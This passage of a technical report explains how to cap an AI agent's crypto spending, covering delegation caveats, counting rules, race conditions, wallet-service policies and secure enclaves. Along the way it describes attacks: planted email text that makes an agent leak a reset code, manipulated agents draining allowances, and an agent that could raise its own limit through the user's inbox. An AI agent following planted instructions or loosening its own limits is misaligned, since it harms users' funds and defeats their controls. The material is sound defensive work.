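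ERC-7715 states that the permissions a wallet grants may differ from those the application requested. In the standard's example, an application requests an allowance of 500 million wei (the smallest unit of ether), with an expiry time and no adjustments allowed. The wallet returns an allowance 65,536 times as large, with no expiry time. Both sums are tiny, and the mismatch is probably a mistake in the example. Because the granted permissions can differ, an operator should check the wallet's response, and a user should rely on the wallet's screen rather than the application's description.

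ERC-7715 covers only the communication between application and wallet. It requires wallets to enforce permissions correctly but does not define how, so the user has to trust the wallet's developers.

### Where the limit sits and how much it can express

*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies designs for authorising payments by where the check happens and how much the rules can express. The check can happen in a contract the agent calls, in the token contract or in the user's wallet. The most basic rules only list permitted functions, more detailed ones limit single transactions, and the most expressive also depend on time or past spending.

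| Where the check happens | Rules it usually supports | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract the agent calls | Which functions each role may call | DX Terminal Pro's vaults, where the operator role could swap but not withdraw | A bad trade through a permitted function |
| The token contract | One spender and one amount | An allowance of 700 USDC for an exchange | When the spender takes the money, and where it goes |
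| The user's wallet | Functions, arguments, times and running totals | Session keys and delegations | Withdrawals under an allowance, and anything the rules leave out |

A wallet can't enforce its daily caps, however detailed, on withdrawals made under an allowance. The token contract can check those withdrawals, but it doesn't track spending by day. The running example therefore needs both kinds of check.

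MetaMask offers a caveat that caps transfers per period, and the richest category that Zhang and colleagues describe includes cumulative limits. Their claim that all these designs judge payments one at a time and miss cumulative spending is therefore overstated. Their more convincing objection is that every design assumes the agent proposes transactions for the user's benefit, so a manipulated agent can make a series of harmful trades that each satisfy the rules.

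### A complete permission for the running example

Suppose the exchange has a function "swap" that takes five arguments: the token paid, the token bought, the amount, the minimum to receive, and the recipient. Before the week starts, the user grants the exchange an allowance of 700 USDC, so the agent never needs to call "approve". The user then signs two delegations for each day, one to buy RED and one to buy BLUE. Both have the same ID, and MetaMask's "id" caveat lets the agent use only one of them. The table shows the conditions for buying RED and what the agent could do if the user left out just one of them.

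| Condition | Setting | What its omission would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The agent's address | Anyone with a copy could make the trade |
| Contract | The exchange | The agent could swap on any other exchange that still has an old allowance |
| Function | "swap" | The agent could call other functions that accept the same arguments, such as one that opens a loan |
| Token bought | RED | The agent could buy a worthless token from the attacker who created it |
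| Recipient | The user's account | The exchange could deliver the RED to an attacker |
| Amount | 100 USDC | One swap could use the whole allowance of 700 USDC |
| Minimum received | 98 RED | A sandwich attack could take much of the value |
| ID | One per day | The agent could repeat the swap seven times in a row |
| Start time | The beginning of that day | The agent could use all seven days' delegations on the first day |
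| Expiry | The end of that day | The agent could save up unused delegations and spend them all on the last day |

If the daily delegations had only expiry times, they would all be valid on the first day, so they would not enforce a daily limit. The user should also set the amount of ether sent with the call to zero, since a call can send ether as well as instructions.

MetaMask's *Caveats reference* includes a caveat called "exactExecution" that fixes the contract, the amount of ether and the complete call. With the ID and the two times, it would cover everything in the table except the agent's address, which is in the delegation itself. This permission is very safe but rather clumsy, because the agent can only choose between RED and BLUE and decide when to buy. It needs further delegations to sell, and the minimum of 98 RED may be far from the market price by the end of the week.

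To give the agent more freedom, the user can fix only some of the arguments. MetaMask's "allowedCalldata" caveat compares the bytes at a chosen position with an expected value. After the 4 bytes that select the function, each simple argument takes 32 bytes. The recipient is the fifth argument, so it starts at position 4 + 4 × 32 = 132. A developer who enters 100 instead would fix the fourth argument, the minimum price, and let the agent choose any recipient.

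This method is much less reliable for lists and other arguments of variable length. The call stores their contents elsewhere and includes a number that gives their position. An attacker could leave the expected bytes in place and change the number so that the exchange reads different ones. MetaMask strongly recommends using the caveat only for arguments of fixed length, which rules out a simple check on exchanges that take a list of tokens to trade through.

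A simple payment cap can also leave the recipient unrestricted. MetaMask's "erc20TransferAmount" caveat takes only a token and a maximum amount. If the maximum is 100 USDC and there is no other caveat, a manipulated agent can send all 100 USDC to a stranger. The user has to restrict the recipient separately.

The full permission limits the agent and the operator to 100 USDC per day, provided the operator has no other key to the account. It does not fully protect the user from the exchange, because a flaw in the exchange's code could let someone take the 700 USDC allowance at once, though the 300 USDC reserve would remain.

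### When "approve" stays callable

Many users would rather not grant the allowance themselves, so a developer may let the agent do it. If the permission also includes the USDC contract and its "approve" function without fixing the arguments, an attacker could manipulate the agent into approving the attacker's address for 1,000 USDC.

This transaction moves no USDC, so a cap on transfers counts zero and a check on the account's balance afterwards finds no change. The attacker then calls "transferFrom" on the USDC contract, which checks the allowance and pays out 1,000 USDC. This call doesn't go through the account, so the account's validation code and the caveats never run, and a single withdrawal exceeds the daily limit and breaks the reserve.

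The attacker can also wait, because the allowance outlasts the agent's one-week permission.

The user can close this gap by fixing both the spender and the amount, so that the agent can approve only the exchange and only for 100 USDC. It is safer still to approve the exchange, make the swap and reset the allowance to zero in one transaction. MetaMask also has a caveat that lets an agent clear existing allowances but not create or increase them. A user could give this permission to a separate monitoring service at little risk, since the worst it could do is interrupt trading.

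### When an allowed contract forwards other calls

Some exchange contracts include a general function that takes another contract's address and a call, and forwards the call to that contract. Developers use such functions to combine several trades. If the permission allows this function, the account checks only the outer call, which uses a permitted function on a permitted contract. A harmful instruction inside the arguments can therefore pass the check.

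Suppose the user has granted such an exchange an allowance of 700 USDC. A manipulated agent asks the exchange to forward a "transferFrom" call to the USDC contract that moves 700 USDC from the user to an attacker. The USDC contract makes the transfer because the call comes from the exchange, which has an allowance. A caveat that checks the balance afterwards could cancel this transaction, because the account lost more than 100 USDC.

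But if the exchange forwards calls for anyone, the attacker can send it the same instruction without going through the agent, and none of the user's caveats will run. The user should never grant an allowance to a contract like this, however strict the agent's permission is.

ERC-7710 supports several ways of executing a call, including "delegatecall", in which the user's account runs another contract's code as if it were its own. That code can then do anything the account can do. An agent's permission should therefore allow only ordinary calls, and MetaMask's caveat contracts can enforce this restriction.

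### Standards written specifically for agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), published as a draft, proposed a way for agents to find and assess one another. It defines three public registries: one gives each agent an identity and a link to a description, one records feedback from clients, and one records independent checks of an agent's work. A later text of the standard states that payments are "not covered here", and it contains no cap, allowlist or other spending rule. An agent with a high average score can still empty an account if it has an unrestricted key. One person can also inflate an agent's score by creating many clients to praise it.

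*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) includes limits. It defines a wallet that executes an agent's transaction only with cryptographic proof that the transaction follows the owner's policy. It began as a proposal in March 2026, and Ethereum's standards site now lists it as Final. That status means only that the text is settled; auditors may not have tested an implementation, and wallets may not have adopted it.

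In a longer version of *ERC-8196*, the owner sets a policy that specifies permitted actions and contracts, a maximum value per transaction, a start and end time, and a limit on the agent's risk score from another standard, ERC-8126. A daily maximum is optional. This version is probably earlier, because it still requires registration under ERC-8004. The agent signs the action and a fingerprint of the policy to prove which policy it invoked, but the wallet's code still has to check that the action complies.

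Two details of that text could mislead a user. It gives both maximums in wei, but a call that transfers USDC normally carries no ether. A wallet that checks only the ether value would therefore allow a USDC transfer of any size, so the developer also has to read the token amount from the call. The field for the risk score is called "minVerificationScore", but lower scores are safer, and the wallet rejects agents that score above the chosen number. An operator who enters 80 to be strict would admit riskier agents than one who enters 20.

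*A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), posted on an Ethereum developers' forum, describes ERC-8226, a draft in which the user grants one agent a mandate with a cap per transaction, a total cap and a time limit. A smart account, a dedicated contract or the token contract itself can then enforce the mandate. A token that checked the mandate before every transfer could also catch withdrawals under an allowance, which bypass the account. This would protect the user only if the token's developers built in the check and applied it to spenders the agent had approved as well as to the agent.

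## How a spending limit is counted

The permission in the previous section lets the agent make one purchase of 100 USDC per day. Each day's delegation runs from midnight to midnight, so the agent can buy at 23:59 on the first day and again at 00:01 on the second, spending 200 USDC within two minutes without breaking the permission. A user who wants no more than 100 USDC to leave the account in any 24 hours needs a different rule. "100 USDC a day" can describe either rule, so whoever writes the enforcing code has to choose one.

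### Four counting rules

A per-transaction cap of 100 USDC allows any payment of up to 100 USDC. The code stores nothing between payments, so the agent can empty an account holding 1,000 USDC by sending ten payments of 100 USDC in a row.

A lifetime cap stores one number, the total *s* spent so far. With a cap of 700 USDC, the code approves a payment of *x* if *s* + *x* ≤ 700 and then adds *x* to *s*. The agent can't spend more than 700 USDC in total, but it can spend all of it in the first minute.

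A fixed-period cap also stores the number of the current period. If counting starts at time *t*₀ and a day has 86,400 seconds, a payment at time *t* falls in day *k* = ⌊(*t* − *t*₀) / 86,400⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. When *k* is higher than the stored number, the code stores the new number and resets *s* to zero. Then, if *s* + *x* ≤ 100, it approves the payment and adds *x* to *s*.

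A rolling window stores the time and amount of each recent payment. When a request arrives, the code deletes every entry that is at least 24 hours old, adds up the rest, and approves the payment if that sum plus the requested amount is at most 100 USDC. After a purchase of 100 USDC at 23:59, it refuses every payment until 23:59 the next day.

| Rule | What the code stores | Most that can leave in two minutes | Most that can leave in the week |
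|---|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap of 100 USDC | Nothing | 1,000 USDC | 1,000 USDC |
| Lifetime cap of 700 USDC | One total | 700 USDC | 700 USDC |
| Fixed daily cap of 100 USDC | One total and a day number | 200 USDC | 700 or 800 USDC |
| Rolling 24-hour cap of 100 USDC | Each recent payment | 100 USDC | 700 USDC |

The 800 USDC total depends on how many periods the permission overlaps. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the total allowed by a cap of *p* per period as *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of periods the permission touches. Seven full calendar days give 7 × 100 = 700 USDC. But if the permission runs from noon on Monday to noon the following Monday, it touches eight calendar days, so 800 USDC can leave. That would reduce the user's reserve from 300 USDC to 200. A permission with no end date touches an unlimited number of periods, so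 a daily cap doesn't limit its total.

This mistake is easy to miss. You et al. tested wallet permissions against what a buyer had approved, and 265 faulty permissions passed both a check of their visible fields and an address allowlist. Some were faulty because their total over several periods exceeded the buyer's cap. In the running example, the developer can start the count when the permission starts or add a lifetime cap of 700 USDC. Either change protects the reserve, but only the rolling window prevents the two purchases around midnight.

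A rolling window costs more gas because the contract has to store and read every recent payment. A developer can store hourly totals instead. Any 24 hours can touch 25 clock hours, so the code adds up the latest 25 totals. The cap still holds for every 24-hour stretch, though some of the allowance comes back up to an hour late. Another method that uses less gas is to refill an allowance of 100 USDC at a steady rate over 24 hours. However, the agent can spend 100 USDC at once and then spend the refill as it arrives, so nearly 200 USDC can leave on the first day.

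Wallet services differ in how clearly they describe the way they count spending. Cobo, a wallet provider, counts back from the moment of each operation and offers windows of 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days, all of which can apply at once. Circle requires four caps, per transaction, per day, per week and per month, each at least as large as the one before. In October 2026, Circle's documentation described the caps as running over a rolling window. The December version no longer includes that phrase and doesn't define when a day begins. To find out whether 200 USDC can leave a wallet around midnight, a user would have to ask Circle or try it with real money, since the caps don't apply on test networks.

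### What counts as spending

A transfer of 100 USDC to a shop is plainly spending, but a swap is less clear because something comes back. Suppose every swap costs 2.3 per cent, as in DX Terminal Pro, and the agent buys RED with 100 USDC and immediately sells it for about 95.5 USDC. A gross counter records 100 USDC and allows no more purchases that day. A net counter subtracts what came back, records 4.5 USDC, and lets the agent trade again with the remaining 95.5 USDC. After 15 such round trips, about half of the 100 USDC has gone.

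A more dangerous flaw of net counting is that selling tokens increases how much the agent can send away. If the agent first sells some of the user's existing RED for 500 USDC, a simple net counter stands at minus 500, and the agent can then send 600 USDC to a stranger. Gross counting is safer for a cap on payments, but neither method counts swaps between RED and BLUE, because they move no USDC. Ten such swaps, each losing 2.3 per cent, would use up about 21 per cent of the tokens' value. Catching this requires a separate limit on losses, such as the session loss budget in Proof-Gated Signing, a design covered later.

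Network fees, which the account pays in ether, need their own cap. At the fee in the earlier example, an agent that sends one simple transfer every five minutes pays about 0.073 ether a day.

Allowances are the hardest case because the spender uses them after the agent grants them. Circle counts each approval at its full amount when the agent submits it, so a swap counts once, at its approval step. If the agent tries to approve an exchange to spend 700 USDC under a daily cap of 100 USDC, Circle rejects the request. An approval counts toward the daily cap even if the trade never happens, which is one reason to approve only what the next trade needs.

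Counting an allowance when the agent approves it limits the total spent over the week, but not the amount spent each day. Suppose the agent approves a different exchange for 100 USDC on each of the first six days, and none of the exchanges collects. On the seventh day, the agent pays 100 USDC directly and all six exchanges collect. The counter never records more than 100 USDC in a day, but 700 USDC leave on the seventh. Resetting the allowance to zero in the same transaction as the swap avoids this. Circle also warns that its rules leave older allowances in place and that a spender can use them without going through Circle, so the user should cancel them before the week starts.

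### Limits set in dollars

A single dollar limit can cover USDC, RED and BLUE. The code multiplies each amount by a price from a price feed, a service or contract that publishes market prices, so the limit is only as accurate as the feed. If the limit is *D* dollars, the market price is *m* and the feed's price is *f*, tokens worth up to *D* × *m* / *f* dollars can leave. Suppose RED trades at 1 dollar and the feed reports 0.50. A limit of 100 dollars then allows 200 RED, worth 200 dollars, to leave. If the feed reports 2 dollars, only 50 RED can leave, which may block a legitimate trade but doesn't lose any funds.

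An attacker can cause the harmful error if the code takes its price from one small pool. The pool in the first section held 10,000 USDC and 10,000 RED. If the attacker sells 4,142 RED into it, the pool then holds 14,142 RED and 7,071 USDC, and the price of RED halves to 0.50 USDC. A manipulated agent can now send the attacker 200 RED under a cap of 100 dollars. The attacker then buys back the 4,142 RED for the 2,929 USDC received from the sale. Moving the price costs only gas if there are no trading fees and nobody else trades in between.

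If a token's price feed is unavailable, Cobo skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed, which can be worse than applying the limit with a wrong price. Cobo also offers limits in a token's own units, which need no price, so a user who sets a dollar limit should set one of these too.

Smart accounts under ERC-4337 face another obstacle. For requests in the shared queue, a companion standard, ERC-7562, limits what validation code can read. The code can read the account's own storage, but generally not a price stored in an unrelated contract, and it cannot read the current time. Without these limits, one price change could invalidate many requests that bundlers had already tested. The account can check the price during execution instead, but it then pays the fee even if the check fails.

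A daily cap can work within these rules. Each request specifies the day it belongs to, and the validation code adds the payment to that day's total. The code then returns the start and end of that day as the request's time limits, and the EntryPoint, which can check the current time, rejects the request at any other time.

### Totals spread over several counters

All of these rules assume that one counter records all the spending. If the user installs three session keys, each capped at 100 USDC a day, the keys can together spend 300 USDC a day. More generally, Wei and Xiong (2026) note in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that somebody who splits a goal into *n* tasks, each with a fresh budget *B*, can spend *nB*. They propose one rolling budget per user that carries over between tasks, and issuing each new grant only against what remains of it.

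An agent that spends on several networks can exceed its total limit, because a contract counts only the spending on its own network. The user can divide the limit in advance, for example 50 USDC on Ethereum, 30 on Base and 20 on Arbitrum, another Ethereum-compatible network. This keeps total spending within 100 USDC but leaves money unused on one network when the agent needs it on another.

A service that signs for every network can keep one total across them instead. Stablecoin Insider reports that Circle does this, so spending on Base reduces what the wallet can spend on Arbitrum. Users can also set a limit for a single network, and Circle applies whichever limit is stricter. A network with neither a global limit nor its own limit gets a default of 100 USDC per month. The global limit covers only Ethereum-compatible networks and only requests that go through Circle, and the user has to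 trust Circle to keep the count.

When an owner runs many agents, their individual limits can add up to far more than the owner is willing to risk. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates 50 agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per call, whose owner tolerates a total exposure of $250,000. If each agent makes one call at its cap, together they move $2.5 million, and limiting how often each agent can make calls does not change that.

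Even a shared counter can fail if two requests arrive at once. As with the two bundled swaps in the previous section, a signing service that checks two requests for 60 USDC before it records either will sign both, even if together they exceed the limit. This flaw is older than AI agents. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments company ChainIT, describes it as a weakness of ordinary payment limits too.

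*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this race with three agents that made paid calls to a language model at the same time. The budget covered model fees rather than crypto. Each call cost 23 units, but the software estimated 31 in advance to be safe.

| How the agents used the budget | Budget | What happened | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | All three calls went ahead and cost 69 | 30 of 30 |
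| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | Only one reservation of 31 fitted at a time | 0 of 30 |
| Separate parts of 20 each | 60 | No call went ahead | 0 of 30 |
| Separate parts of 33 each | 100 | All three calls went ahead and cost 69 | 0 of 30 |

The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race works but not how often it would happen in practice. Khan did find 11 cases of it in public bug reports about agent frameworks. The table also shows that the safe approach can block calls the budget would cover. A budget of 60 could have paid for two calls, but splitting it into three equal parts allowed none.

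A contract that checks and updates its total in a single step avoids this race, because the network runs transactions one after another. Signing services and operators' servers handle many requests at once, so they need a lock.

### Reserving money before signing

Checking a request against the spending limit does not set aside money for it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore separates the advance check, which only rejects requests that cannot fit within the limit, from a reservation, which sets the money aside.

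1. The service locks the budget, so no other request can read or change it.
2. It adds up the money already spent, the money reserved for pending payments and the new amount. If the sum exceeds the cap, it refuses the request.
3. Otherwise, it adds the new amount to the reserved total, releases the lock, and only then signs.
4. When the payment settles, the service moves the amount from reserved to spent. If the payment can no longer happen, it cancels the reservation.

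With a cap of 100 USDC, the first request for 60 now reserves 60, and the second fails because 60 + 60 exceeds 100. Wei and Xiong prove that this method keeps the total of reserved and spent money within the cap for any number of agents, retries and delays. This holds because the total starts within the cap, a reservation succeeds only if the total stays within it, and settling a payment only moves money from reserved to spent. Each payment also needs an identifier that stays the same across retries, or a retry after a timeout could pay twice.

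If a blockchain transaction has not settled, the service should keep the money reserved until another transaction has used the same counter, the number that prevents replays, or the signature has expired. It should not release the money just because ten minutes have passed, since the signed transaction could still be valid. As You and colleagues note, anyone with a copy can submit it until the account uses up that number. In *Agent libOS*, the software charges the full reserved amount if the result of an operation is unclear and no better measurement exists.

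Reservations suit crypto payments better than model calls, because a transfer of 60 USDC costs exactly 60 USDC plus the network fee, while Khan's default method had to reserve four to six times the actual cost of model calls. Reservations should also be fast enough. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, reserving and confirming took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second, although the test ran in one computer's memory, without the backups or crash recovery a real wallet service would need.

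The proof depends on the record of spending being accurate and reachable. Wei and Xiong require the service to refuse payments when it cannot reach that record. An operator who keeps the record can reset the total to zero, as with any check that runs on the operator's own server.

### Dividing one budget among several agents

A user or operator can also give each agent its own part of the budget. In *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a contract formally describes what an agent must do, how much it may use and when it must stop. It need not run on a blockchain. Under the framework's conservation law, the agents' total consumption must not exceed the budget of the parent that created them, so the parent hands out parts that add up to no more than its own budget.

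Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the budget for unexpected costs and dividing the rest among the agents equally, by the expected difficulty of their tasks, or by negotiation. With 10 of 100 USDC held back, three agents would get 30 USDC each under an equal split, or 45, 30 and 15 if their tasks had difficulty weights of 3, 2 and 1. When an agent finishes, its unspent money returns to a shared pool, so the excess isn't wasted if its share was too large.

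Ye and Tan tested the framework with three agents that researched 50 topics, and reported no violations of the conservation law, meaning that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget. An individual agent could still exceed its share. The budgets were in text tokens, the units in which providers measure model use, not crypto tokens. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software could count the tokens used by each model call only after the call had ended. A wallet knows the amount of a transfer before signing it, so it can refuse a transfer that would break the limit.

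The software that divides the budget can contain mistakes. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts each child agent's allowance from the parent agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 units that gave a child −50 ended up with 150. The next version fixed this.

Software can count each payment against the caps of the agent that makes it and every parent above it, as *Agent libOS* does for computing resources. For example, three agents could have caps of 50 USDC each under a parent cap of 100 USDC. If two of them spent their full amount, the parent's cap would block the third from spending. This leaves less money idle than subtracting a fixed share for each agent from the parent's budget, but one manipulated agent can use up money that the others were relying on.

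### How many payments, and which ones

Some products do not limit total spending. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports on wallets that the internet company Cloudflare has announced for agents to pay for web requests through a protocol called x402. The wallets' spending controls limit single payments but not the total of a series, so the application that uses the wallet has to control the total. At the time of the report, users could only claim names for their wallets, so no real spending had yet tested the controls. Circle and Cobo, by contrast, already offer caps on totals.

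A cap on total spending doesn't control which payments use it up. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a budget "bounds how many calls happen, not which ones". In an example called Budget Race, an agent may send only one message. It reads the user's calendar and a secret reset code, and then an email from an attacker. The email asks for a meeting, which the agent should answer by sending the calendar, but it also contains an instruction to include the reset code. The model follows the attacker's instruction first and sends the attacker the code. This uses up the budget, so the monitor blocks the reply that the user wanted.

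In a second example, Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. The budget is already empty when the planted instruction arrives, and Dongol proved that no instruction to send a message can then succeed, whatever its wording. In practice, an agent should spend its budget before it reads anything a stranger could have written.

Dongol's model covers information leaks by agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, and it excludes agents whose model chooses every action. The trading agent is one of those excluded, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but it clearly has the same weakness. If planted text reaches the agent just after midnight, the attacker can decide where the day's 100 USDC goes before the agent makes the trade the user wanted. The counter then stands at 100, and the account refuses the user's trade.

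Spending the budget before the agent reads anything would help with a regular payment, such as a subscription, which the software can make each morning. It is much less useful for trading, because the agent has to read prices and perhaps news first. The user can instead divide the daily budget by purpose, with 60 USDC that can only buy RED and 40 USDC that can only buy BLUE, and all purchases delivered to the user's own account. Planted text could still trigger a purchase at a bad time, but it could not spend RED's share on BLUE or send either share to a stranger.

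## Limits enforced by wallet services and secure hardware

A company's servers, rather than a contract, track Circle's total across several networks. Those servers can enforce a limit because the agent has no key to the user's account and has to ask a wallet service to sign each transaction. A policy engine checks the request against the rules, and the service signs, refuses or asks a person to decide. The network rejects any transaction without a valid signature, so the agent can't get around a rule that covers the request.

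The agent holds a credential that identifies it to the service. A thief who copies the credential can request anything the rules allow, so the rules matter as much as they do for a session key.

### How Fireblocks handles an agent's payment

Fireblocks, which stores and moves crypto for businesses, publishes an agent that pays for web services over x402. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* describes the sequence.

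1. The agent requests a resource from a website, which replies with a price and the payment methods it accepts.
2. The agent writes a payment authorisation, a structured message that includes the amount and the recipient.
3. It sends the message to Fireblocks, using a software account with limited rights.
4. Fireblocks checks the message against its rules and signs it if they allow it.
5. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached, and the website has a settlement service, called a facilitator, collect the money on the blockchain.

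The agent's own code does not cap spending per payment or per period. It normally checks that the vault, the account it pays from, holds enough money, but Fireblocks warns that "a funded vault pays whatever the merchant quotes" unless a rule prevents it. An optional setting makes the agent return a preview and wait for a second call marked as confirmed. A manipulated model could make that second call itself, so this setting is not a hard limit either.

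Fireblocks recommends controls on its own side. The agent's software account should be able to sign transactions but not edit rules, and should have access to only one vault, holding only a small working budget. The company also recommends a cap per payment, an hourly or daily cap, a list of permitted recipients, and a human approver for larger sums.

Fireblocks' *About Policies* explains that the engine reads policy rules from top to bottom and applies the first match. If the first rule allows any USDC transfer to an exchange and the second blocks transfers above 100 USDC, a 500 USDC transfer to the exchange matches the first rule and goes through, so stricter rules belong at the top.

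It is unclear whether the recommended caps work for the agent's payments. An x402 authorisation is a "typed message", structured text that the account signs without sending a transaction. According to *About Policies*, rules for typed messages have no field for the amount, the destination or a time limit, so they can allow the messages, block them or send them to an approver, but they can't cap the payments. Fireblocks is testing a feature that adds amounts and destinations, with ready-made settings for three trading platforms, but it lists no limit per period. Fireblocks may handle x402 payments in some other way. Until a company has tested its cap with an x402 payment that exceeds it, the company should treat the vault's balance as the real limit.

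Other services' policy engines can read such messages. Fordefi's *Set Policy Rules for Message Signatures* describes an engine that treats signed token permits as allowances and checks their dollar value. Turnkey, another wallet service, publishes a sample rule for signed USDC payments but warns that the rule permits any recipient and any amount until the developer restricts them.

The swaps in the running example are contract calls, and Fireblocks' *Policy rule parameters* states that time limits work only for transfers. A Fireblocks rule therefore can't directly enforce a limit of 100 USDC per day on swaps.

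### Circle, Alchemy and Privy

Three other products place the key and the rules differently. Alchemy sells developers access to blockchains, and Privy provides wallets that other companies build into their applications.

| Service | Where the key is | Limits on the agent | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | Split into two shares, which the agent never sees | Caps on USDC and EURC (Circle's euro coin), and lists of contracts and recipients | Anyone who can log in and read codes sent to the user's email address |
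| Alchemy command-line session | With a partner company, Privy by default | A list of permitted actions and an expiry time, but no general spending cap | Whoever controls the Alchemy dashboard |
| Privy wallet | Split into shares and protected by secure hardware | Recipients, contracts, arguments, amounts and some totals over time | The owner of the rules, who may be the user, the operator or a group |

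Circle says it cannot move funds without the user's authorisation, but notes that an agent with access to the user's inbox can log in and "perform all wallet operations". Circle sends the codes that confirm rule changes to the same email address, so the agent could apparently raise its own limit. A user who wants one assistant for both email and payments should register the wallet to an address the assistant can't read.

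Circle's caps also don't cover RED and BLUE, which need address rules instead. Circle's contract list checks only which contract the agent calls, so if the list includes the USDC contract, the agent can approve any spender, up to the caps, unless a separate recipient rule prevents it.

Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) describes a session that starts with a new pair of keys on the agent's machine. The user approves the public key, together with a list of actions such as sending or swapping. Alchemy's servers check each request against the session before it reaches Privy, but a session that permits sending doesn't limit the amount. Every x402 request must include a maximum payment, but an agent that writes the command can also choose that maximum.

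Alchemy directs developers who need a real spending cap to session keys on a smart account. Its example of 100 USDC over 24 hours combines a total allowance with an expiry time. The allowance doesn't renew the next day, so this report's running example would need either seven such permissions with different start times or an account contract that tracks spending by day.

How well Privy protects a user's spending limit from the operator depends on who owns the rules. A developer can make either the user's passkey or the operator's server key the owner. The owner can change the rules, but an agent added as a signer cannot change them or export the wallet's key. According to Privy's *Authorization signatures*, Privy requires the owner's signature for a change only if the developer has set an owner. Two applications built on Privy can therefore look the same to a user even though the operator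 can rewrite the limit in only one of them.

### Splitting a key between several computers

Fireblocks and Circle use multi-party computation, which lets several computers sign together without any of them having the whole key. In the simplest method, each computer holds a share, and the shares add up to the key. Suppose keys are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and sums wrap around after 100. The owner can split the key 47 into 82 and 66, because 82 + 66 = 148 and 148 − 101 = 47. A thief who finds only the 82 learns nothing about the key, which could still be any number from 0 to 100, depending on the other share.

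To sign, each computer calculates with its own share of the key, and the results combine into an ordinary signature without the key being put back together. Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin supports, are the clearest example. Each contains the number *s* = *k* + *e* × *d*, where *d* is the private key, *k* is a secret random number and *e* depends on the message. If *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ and *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂, one computer can calculate *k*₁ + *e* × *d*₁, the other can calculate *k*₂ + *e* × *d*₂, and the results add up to *s*. Ordinary Ethereum accounts use a formula that multiplies secret numbers together, so the computers need extra steps to avoid revealing their shares.

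Splitting a key into shares makes it harder to steal but doesn't limit spending. To enforce a limit, a computer that checks the rules must be able to block the signature. If signing requires two shares, one held by the user and one by the wallet service, the service can refuse a payment but can't make one alone. If any two of three shares are enough and the third is a backup, an operator who holds two can sign without the service and ignore its rules. Each computer that holds a share should also check the request independently. If they all sign whatever one policy server approves, an attacker who takes over that server can get payments signed without stealing any shares.

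### Secure enclaves and proof of the code inside

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. In the most common designs, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even an administrator can't ordinarily read a key inside or alter the running program. Turnkey runs its whole policy engine in an enclave.

An enclave can also prove to a distant user which program it runs. This is called remote attestation.

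1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code it loads.
2. The enclave creates a report that contains the fingerprint and, in a typical wallet design, a public key whose private half never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. On Intel's chips, as *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains, a special "Quoting Enclave" does this.
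4. The user's software checks the signature. It then compares the fingerprint with one it has computed from the published source code.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of secure hardware, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. The spending limit is usually data that the program reads after it starts, so the fingerprint can be the same whether the cap is 100 USDC or 10,000 USDC. The user has to check that the published code accepts new limits only from the user.

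The running total needs protection too. An enclave normally encrypts its records and saves them on the host's disk. A dishonest host can't edit them but may be able to restore yesterday's copy, in which today's 100 USDC is still unspent. To prevent this, the code needs a counter that the host can't decrease.

Privy uses an enclave, but its *Overview* says that limits on transfer size rely on a simulation outside it. Elsewhere, Privy writes that the enclave evaluates all policy rules. A user who depends on a size limit should ask which description applies, because attestation doesn't cover code that runs outside the enclave. The totals that Privy tracks over time cover only two Ethereum signing methods, neither of which signs typed messages.

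Researchers have locked an account's key inside an enclave that signs only under set conditions, a technique they call key encumbrance. Yu, in a Stanford University project paper, describes a system called Liquefaction that lets several people share one account under different rules. They can also trade tokens meant to be non-transferable, because the tokens stay at the same address while control of the key changes. A user could have the enclave sign up to 100 USDC of an agent's payments per day, while the user keeps control of everything else. *TEE-based Encumbered Wallets* adds that such rules work on any blockchain, including those without smart accounts. But the enclave has to generate the key itself, because anyone with an earlier copy could ignore the rules.

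*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes running the agent inside a secure enclave and having the wallet contract pay only if a request carries an attestation or comes from a registered enclave key. This stops an operator from substituting a modified agent. An unmodified agent misled by planted text would still pass the check, so the contract also needs a spending cap.

### What physical access can break

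In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in current Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between processor and memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). The researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations.

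An attacker with an attestation key can falsely certify that code is running in an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the researchers forged a report with a nonsensical fingerprint, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their enclaves' protections, and AMD plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

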